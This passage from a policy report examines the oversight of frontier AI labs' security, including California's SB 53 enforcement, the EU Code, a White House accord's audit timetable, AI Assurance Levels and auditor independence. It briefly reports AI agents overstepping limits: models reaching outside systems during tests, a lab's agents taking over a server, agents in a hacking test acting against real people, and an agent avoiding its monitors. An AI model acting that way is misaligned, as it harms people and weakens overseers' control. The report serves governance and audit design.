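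Mercor had to write to its contractors because American state laws protect personal data. Model weights aren't personal data, so those laws wouldn't require a supplier that lost only weights to notify anyone. A lab therefore has to put a duty to notify it in its contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to call within 24 hours of suspecting a breach. Otherwise the lab may not learn of the theft for weeks, and the Code's five-day reporting period doesn't start until it does.

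### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and the framework's wording was ambiguous. In November, California sued OpenAI, seeking $2,500 per violation. That is the amount in the state's older law on unfair business practices and is far below SB 53's maximum.

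On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, order recalls and impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the preceding year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

For a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, in California. Such a lab would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a lawsuit than about California's fine.

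From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that could compromise a lab's security. After a year like 2026, a count of zero would suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that labs are reading it narrowly.

### Is a published plan enough?

Supporters of the California approach argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma because acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. The state can then use what it learns to write stricter rules.

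This is a reasonable argument for security, where the evidence for most standards is weak. A law written in 2024 might have required measures against outside hackers and said nothing about a lab's own agents taking over a server. But the study doesn't treat disclosure as sufficient. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says that California must strengthen independent assessment and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the study's writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

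Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law has no systematic way to check whether a company complies, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A journalist could not see, for example, that an employee had copied model weights without approval.

SB 53 made the promises in labs' frameworks binding, which also gives lawyers a reason to make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks were already vague in places before then. Suppose one lab promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and another promises "appropriate access controls". If both let an administrator make a copy alone, only the first has clearly broken its framework. An Illinois auditor would catch the first lab's breach but could do little about the second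 lab's wording.

Minimum standards would fix this, but they could turn security into a checklist. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, without specifying what those protections were. The EU Code is more specific but lets labs use equivalent measures, which seems a better compromise than requiring only a plan or imposing a rigid list. It may already influence American practice, because a lab that signs has to protect the same weights wherever it keeps them. Nobody has yet shown that signatories' weights are harder to steal.

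The case for a minimum legal requirement is strongest for incident reporting. Uncertainty about which controls work is a reason to be careful about requiring them and to collect evidence. A confidential report of every confirmed weight theft would provide some of that evidence with little burden on the lab.

Congress could override state laws before these questions are settled. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a single national framework. Congress seems not to have passed one, and the White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, including on audits. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go much further than the state laws. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of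 Energy. The department could ask for the model weights, which would create another place from which they could be stolen.

All three state laws allow a federal reporting rule to stand in for their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. A national law that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would leave California's rules largely unchanged but end the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one takes place.

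## External audits and the White House accord

The main federal commitment on audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the two-page document, one page of which is signatures, creates no new regulatory requirements.

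### Four layers and their dates

The companies promised four layers of controls and checks. On 3 December, they agreed on dates for each with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
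|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
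| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

On this schedule, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the board committee may well hold its first compliance review with only reports from the company's own staff.

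The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September, it was to assess whether the controls work. The White House's December statement describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Monitoring models is itself a control, which someone else would have to audit. This may just be loose wording, but a company could use it to call a monitoring contractor its auditor.

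### What the companies have not settled

The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an accounting firm, a penetration-testing company or a non-profit that tests models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The choice of auditor is also political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

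The companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but for now each seems free to write its own. An auditor who checks a lab against the lab's own standards can truthfully report that it passed, even if those standards are low.

One published alternative is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test AI agents. The practices include testing and securing the monitoring systems, checking containment before restarting agents, and notifying the government. An auditor could check most of them. But the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent acts without direction from its operator or an attacker, so the definition excludes an agent that a spy has hijacked.

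The companies have published no common terms for auditors' access, so a lab could give an auditor two weeks with its documents or several months of access to its systems.

If an audit finds a problem, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The reported terms don't require the company to tell the government or the public, stop using a model, or keep an auditor whose report it dislikes. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but that is a weak threat against a lab that hires an undemanding auditor on time. Starting in 2028, the Illinois law will at least require labs to publish a redacted audit report.

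### How far the accord covers security

The accord is mainly about how models behave. The internal controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks from what a model might do by itself or help someone do. None of the reported terms mentions theft of model weights, dishonest employees or suppliers. An auditor could therefore find every control in order at a lab where one administrator, acting alone, can copy the weights.

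The clause about models entering systems in unintended ways is the one most closely related to information security. It follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached outside systems during tests, including in the attack on Hugging Face in July. To contain agents, a lab needs isolated networks, narrow permissions and logs that agents cannot edit, all of which also hinder human insiders. A good audit of containment would therefore reveal much about the lab's security, but little about its defences against a bribed custodian or a compromised software update.

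Most suppliers did not sign either. Nvidia did, but Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres run other labs' models, did not.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published eight months before the accord, sets out a much more detailed plan. It proposes that outside experts verify labs' claims about safety and security, using confidential information from the labs. Information security is one of four types of risk the audits would cover, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI.

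They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. In one of their examples, a lab protects its public interface well but leaves its training computers and stored weights exposed. An audit of only the interface would be favourable and correct, but a thief would target the exposed systems instead.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues describe them mostly in general terms, but for security their descriptions imply roughly the following.

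| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could conclude about security | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | The written policies for this system have no glaring gaps, if the lab's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | The controls in the sample work as described, or staff are ignoring them | $1 million or more |
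| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, person or decision, plus continuous monitoring | The main protections for the weights work and have kept working | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, surprise inspections by several independent teams | The lab is very unlikely to be hiding a serious weakness, even if it is trying to | Several million dollars a year |

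The levels describe the auditor's confidence in its findings, so a lab with a high AAL may have poor security. An auditor with years of full access could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible. AAL-3 is therefore unrelated to RAND's SL3.

Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every copy of its weights, and its staff made 500 copies last year. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule and asks a manager whether people follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor might check 25 of the 500 copies at random. If ten copies lacked a second approval, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, but if the only bad copy was a theft, the chance of including it would be only 5%.

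At AAL-3, software could check every copy of the weights against its approvals as the copy is made. This would catch a theft unless the thief had altered the log or copied the weights by a route the log didn't cover. At AAL-4, auditors would test the logs and hardware themselves and offer rewards to employees who report theft or hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. In January, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. A three-week AAL-1 engagement would probably let a company say it had kept its promise under the accord. RAND's December assessments may not have reached even AAL-1, since Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems.

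### How this differs from a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 accountant tests the controls the company has listed. Under the AAL proposal, auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the scope if they found something worrying. They would also report on the company's internal models and research computers, which SOC 2 reports often leave out.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it, such as a particular model version or configuration, and to lapse when one of them changes. If a lab moved its weights to a new data centre, a finding about the old one would no longer count. With SOC 2, customers usually wait a year for a new report. The public would also get a summary of the audit, while SOC 2 reports normally stay confidential.

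SOC 2 has some advantages over frontier AI auditing. Its auditors need a licence and work from settled criteria, while Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. An honest SOC 2 Type 2 report is also better evidence than AAL-1 that a particular login control works, because the accountant tests the control over several months instead of relying on the company's word. A lab that replaced its SOC 2 report with an AAL-1 audit would give its customers less information about security.

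### Auditors on the payroll

The accord's checking team and board committee resemble an internal audit function, which most large listed companies already have. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the executives they check cannot easily suppress their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lab might build one. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero on internal audit.

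Gomez and colleagues divide audits into those of models, the systems around them, and governance. Weight protection, access controls, logging and incident response fall under systems. Systems audits need fewer AI specialists than tests of models do, because ordinary IT auditors can already do much of the work. Their results also stay valid for longer, because a lab's access controls change more slowly than findings about a model, which a new jailbreak can make obsolete within days. Even good tests of a model's behaviour do not prevent its theft.

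A lab can employ its own auditors, outsource the audits, or put an employee in charge and bring in outside specialists. The last arrangement looks best for security because permanent staff can handle the most sensitive material, while outsiders add skills and some independence. Auditors could review stable subjects, such as the board's oversight, under an annual plan and check access logs continuously.

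Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries and careers. The accord makes them more independent by having them report to the board committee, but the reported terms do not cover who can dismiss the head of the team. If the chief executive can, the team is much less independent than its reporting line implies.

### Britain's plan for best practice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced a plan on 12 October to develop technical best practice with the labs. The plan, set out in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed the prime minister's September promise to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI thinks existing practices have fallen behind, particularly because risks now appear while a model is still in development. It hopes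 the results could later inform formal technical standards.

This could give auditors a detailed set of practices to check, which the accord and the AAL proposal both lack. AISI is well placed to write it because it has three years of experience testing models and does not sell assessments. But it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", and has no power to do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot even compel a company to share a model. Because AISI relies on the labs' goodwill for access, it may find it hard to publish a standard that they dislike.

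The work has begun with monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, explains how people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions and outputs. It also says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The accord requires auditors to decide whether a lab's monitoring works, but they can't yet look up a standard for how well it should work.

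Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside checks by the companies and qualified third parties. This would solve the access problem for models but do less for security, because a thief can steal a model long before anyone plans to release it.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The accusations against Delve show how serious this problem could become. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result, make auditors disclose financial ties, and stop them from selling consulting to the same client. They accept that these rules wouldn't be enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

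Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit is hard to apply here because there are so few labs. A firm that only audited the six signatories, for equal fees, would get almost 17% of its income from each. It would need other clients, or regulators would have to set a looser limit.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, tested a stronger remedy. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

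The trial changed several things at once, and an auditor's findings about a chimney are easier to recheck than findings about an insider threat programme. The trial is still good evidence that how a company hires and pays its auditor affects what the auditor reports. Labs could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the lab. They wanted progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for each company to hire its own auditor.

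They also propose a non-profit overseer, modelled on the body that the United States created to supervise company auditors after the Enron scandal. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The overseer would need protection from government pressure as well as from the labs. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

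### Too few qualified assessors

The American scheme for defence contractors ran short of assessors, and auditing AI labs requires rarer skills. Many of the best candidates have worked at a lab and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. Someone who had recently left a lab could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit.

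The shortage is less severe for ordinary security. Penetration testers and IT auditors already know how to examine logins, networks and cloud accounts, and a lead auditor could hire them as subcontractors. It is harder to find people who can judge whether a lab has kept poisoned data out of training or would notice an agent that was avoiding its monitors. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and hiring more auditors would not fix that.

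AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost roughly $6 million, at about $1 million each. That is trivial for companies of this size, so money is not the main obstacle. Paying auditors less than the private sector does is not necessarily decisive either, since AISI has attracted strong technical staff on such salaries.

### More people with access to secrets

An outside audit gives more people access to information that a spy would want, and the finished report may give a spy a ready list of the lab's weaknesses. A firm that audits several labs could also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

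The risk of an audit depends on what the auditor needs to see. An auditor can test two-person approval without touching the weights, by trying to copy a decoy file that the lab stores under the same rules. Reading logs and interviewing staff are also fairly safe. Full access to every model, as at AAL-3, is much more dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices, and that the audit be divided so that few people see everything. The full report would go to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and the public would get a summary. Tests could also run inside protected hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the lab. Anthropic and AISI have tried this on NVIDIA H100 chips, but only with small systems that no customer uses.

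Assessors have security problems too. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Nobody stole a lab's secrets, but the incident shows that a lab should vet an auditor as carefully as any other supplier with sensitive access.

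### Standards written by people who sell assessments

*AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, red-teaming and audits to labs and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, are co-founders who own shares in it. Experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. The paper acknowledges that both would tend to increase demand for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper also recommends developing such tools.

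RAND responded by having independent peer reviewers examine the paper. They had no financial interest in the outcome and received the full disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring could favour the companies involved, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This review is a serious safeguard, and better than most industry papers offer. But reviewers cannot tell from the study how the experts would have voted if people with no commercial interest had written the questions. It therefore makes sense to trust the paper's description of the problems more than its exact ranking of audits.

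The same conflict of interest is common in this field. Lahav is also the second author of RAND's 2024 report on security levels, and assessors can now offer to test labs against those levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff of Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, all of which carry out assessments. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells the accredited services the article recommends. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That is probably true, but the rules would also benefit established firms.

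Assessors could draft the standards, and people who don't sell assessments could make the final decision. This would be more practical than excluding all the assessors, which would leave the standards to people who have never tested a lab. AISI could make the final decision in Britain, and the overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose could make it in the United States. Both could also require evidence for each expensive item, such as an audit that included the item and found weaknesses a cheaper audit missed.
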